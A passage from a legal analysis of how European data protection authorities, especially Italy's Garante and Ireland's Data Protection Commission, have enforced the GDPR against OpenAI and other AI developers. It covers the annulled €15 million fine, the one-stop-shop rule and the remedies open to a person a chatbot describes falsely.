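The conditions come closer than any other European order to giving Marta Keel something she could use against a chatbot. The exception for technically impossible corrections weakened them, because OpenAI knew far more than the Garante about what was possible. OpenAI later gave the Canadian regulators a similar reason for blocking people's details when it could not correct an answer.

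The Garante opened formal proceedings in January 2024 and fined OpenAI €15 million on 2 November of that year. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026) lists the violations the Garante found. OpenAI had not notified the Garante of a data breach on 20 March 2023, in which some users saw the titles of other people's conversations. It had no legal basis for training, gave people inadequate information, did not check ages, and had not run an information campaign that the Garante had required. The Garante also ordered a new six-month campaign on radio and television, in newspapers and online.

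The list contains no breach of the accuracy principle, even though the Garante had complained about false statements in March 2023. Even if the fine had survived, it would not have settled a complaint like Arve Hjalmar Holmen's. The fine was also large compared with others. Clearview AI, which collected photographs of faces from the web on a huge scale, had been fined €20 million. The Court of Rome suspended the penalty in March 2025 and annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026.

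### The lead authority rule

The court annulled it because of the GDPR's "one-stop shop", which is meant to spare a company from facing a separate investigation in every country. It works as follows:

1. Each authority can normally act on its own territory.
2. If a company's processing is cross-border, because it takes place in offices in several member states or substantially affects people in more than one, the authorities look for the company's main establishment. This is its central administration in the EU, unless another EU office decides the purposes and means of the processing. If the company has only one establishment in the EU, that one counts.
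3. The authority in that country becomes the lead authority. It investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object.
4. If the lead authority does not accept a serious objection, the EDPB decides the disputed points.
5. If the company has no establishment in the EU, there is no lead authority, and each national authority can act alone.

A national authority other than the lead authority may act when a case affects people only in its own member state, when urgent provisional measures are needed, or when the lead authority declines the case.

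The rule explains why the two enforcement records differ so much. Authorities have treated Google LLC, in California, as the company that decides about delisting. No European office then counts as the main establishment for that activity, so Spain and Sweden could fine Google themselves. OpenAI, by contrast, has an Irish company that Ireland's Data Protection Commission recognises as its EU establishment. Marta Keel can send both complaints to her own country's authority. That authority can decide the complaint about the *Gazette* link itself, but would normally have to pass the one about ChatGPT to the Irish commission. Which authority would handle a complaint about an AI Overview depends on which Google company decides how the summaries work.

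The one-stop shop binds data protection authorities but not courts. Article 79 of the GDPR lets people sue a company in the country where they live, and the Milan judges accepted jurisdiction over Google's American and Irish companies. If a chatbot makes a false statement about Marta Keel, suing at home may be quicker than filing a complaint that gets sent to Ireland, but she would have to find a lawyer and risk the legal costs.

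### Why the Court of Rome annulled the fine

OpenAI had no establishment in the EU when it released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It incorporated OpenAI Ireland on 24 March 2023, four days after the data breach, but the Irish authority did not recognise it as an EU establishment until 15 February 2024. The Garante had opened its formal case three weeks before that recognition and took its decision almost nine months after it.

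The Garante had sent the documents on OpenAI's continuing breaches to Ireland, but argued that it could still punish breaches that had ended before February 2024, because the rules in force at the time should apply. The court disagreed, relying on the EDPB's Opinion 8/2019. Under that opinion, when a company moves or opens its main establishment during an investigation, the new lead authority takes over any case that has not yet reached a final decision.

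Much of the dispute was about the opinion's statement that these questions arise "mainly" with continuing breaches. The Garante read this as limiting the opinion to those breaches, while the court thought the opinion could also cover others. The court added that authorities have to know which of them is competent before they examine the merits, and that they would have to examine the merits to decide whether a breach had ended. It also rejected the argument about the rules in force at the time, because the law had not changed, only where OpenAI was established. Other European authorities had already sent their files to Ireland.

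The court decided only this one of OpenAI's ten grounds of appeal. It did not decide whether OpenAI had a legal basis for training, whether it had informed the public adequately or whether the fine was proportionate. It split the costs because the issues were new. The Garante can still appeal to the Corte di cassazione, as PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* notes.

In *Establish, Then Escape?*, Theodore Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, and Giulio Monga, an Italian data protection lawyer, argue that which authority can act should depend on whether a breach of the law is over or still continuing, and that the court ignored this difference. They argue that taking competence away from Italy does not give it to Ireland, because a lead authority's power depends on an establishment that did not yet exist when the conduct took place. For example, OpenAI's 72-hour deadline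 for reporting the data breach passed before OpenAI Ireland had been incorporated.

If they are right, nobody can now punish OpenAI for what it did during ChatGPT's launch. Other companies could also benefit. About a dozen authorities are investigating DeepSeek, a Chinese developer with no EU establishment. On the court's reasoning, if DeepSeek opened one and had it recognised a month before the first fine, every pending case would end, and the new lead authority might not be able to take them over.

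ADVANT Nctm expects the Irish authority to take up the alleged breaches, so there may be no gap. Article 56 makes the authority of the main establishment competent for the company's cross-border processing, and does not explicitly require the establishment to have existed when the processing took place. An Irish decision on the launch period would test this reading, and Christakis and Monga think the Court of Justice should be asked. Their criticism is strongest for the missed notification, a breach that ended on a particular day. The criticism matters less for people whom chatbots describe today, because Ireland can certainly act on what ChatGPT now says about them.

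Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, still has some power over companies without an EU establishment. In 2025 it fined Luka, the American company behind the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million. Its ban on DeepSeek remained in force in March 2026.

### Ireland's supervision before launch

Ireland's Data Protection Commission therefore matters most for the large chatbots, and it prefers to intervene early. It calls its approach a "quasi-regulatory sandbox", in which companies voluntarily show it planned products and it recommends changes before they start processing personal data.

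Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2026) reports that it engaged with companies about roughly 180 AI products and services between 2021 and 2025, an average of three a month. The companies included Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, X and DeepSeek. The products ranged from language models to age checks and recommendation systems, so the total does not show how many could describe a named person. Most of the contacts ended in recommendations. Woollacott (2026) adds that 72% of the supervisors' decisions involved problems with transparency, though some companies believed they had legitimate reasons for secrecy, such as preventing fraudsters from learning how to evade a detection system.

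The case for this approach is stronger for language models than for search engines, because finished weights are so hard to correct that a change before training is much more effective than an order afterwards. Meta's pause in 2024 lasted almost a year, and the company resumed with better notices, a simpler way to object, and filters on its model's output. The Irish authority took X to the High Court in August 2024 for training its chatbot Grok on users' public posts, and within weeks X agreed to stop using the posts permanently.

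In the newest example, several companies had planned to train models on what their AI agents found in users' email and messages. On 4 December 2026, the Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools and AI model* (2026) announced that they had committed not to. The commitment protects people who never chose the agent, such as Marta Keel when a neighbour gossips about her in a private message. A formal inquiry would probably have taken years to get the same result.

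But the statement does not name the companies or publish their commitments, so outsiders cannot check whether the companies keep them. Recommendations also create no precedent that a person could cite against another company. The authority's September report has no heading for access, accuracy or correction, although the last two matter most to someone a chatbot describes wrongly. Both of noyb's complaints about false statements by ChatGPT have ended up in Dublin, and neither has led to a published decision.

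Critics also doubt that the Irish authority would act firmly if a company refused. noyb says that companies have paid only 0.6% of the fines Ireland has announced against them, but this reflects the companies' appeals, which hold up billions of euros, more than the authority's willingness to issue fines. A better criticism is that the process is slow. noyb complained about Meta on the day the GDPR came into force in May 2018, and in January 2025 the EU's General Court was still deciding whether the Irish authority had to investigate the complaint further. In 2025 Ireland also appointed a former Meta lobbyist as one of the authority's three commissioners.

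### What each kind of order achieves

An authority that wanted to help Marta Keel could choose among very different measures.

| Measure | Example | What it would do for her | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order about one link | National delisting orders | Hide the *Gazette* article in searches for her name | Each search engine needs its own order |
| Change of procedure | Milan, 2026 | Let her send the acquittal and get a reasoned answer | The answer can still be no |
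| Processing ban | Italy, March 2023 | Push the company to create tools for non-users | Cuts off every user in the country |
| Fine | Spain, 2022; Italy, 2024 | Nothing directly | Courts may take years to confirm or annul it |
| Deletion of a model | No known European order against a large language model | Remove whatever the weights hold about her | Destroys a service for millions of people |

A fine looks like the most severe measure, but it did the least for people like her. Courts can also annul fines. In the week before the Rome judgment, a Luxembourg court annulled Amazon's €746 million fine, although it largely agreed that Amazon had broken the GDPR. Italy's ban produced results in four weeks because OpenAI wanted its Italian users back. A ban would not work as well against a company that has few users in the country, or one that has published its model's weights, since people could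 keep running their own copies.

In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, a photo storage company, to delete face recognition models it had trained on users' pictures without proper consent. Under the EDPB's Opinion 28/2024, European authorities can also order a model deleted if the developer trained it unlawfully and deleting part of the data is not enough, but the order must be proportionate. One school bookkeeper's old theft charge would not justify deleting a general chatbot. A developer that built a model mainly from court reports about private individuals, in order to sell background checks on them, would face a much greater risk of a deletion order.
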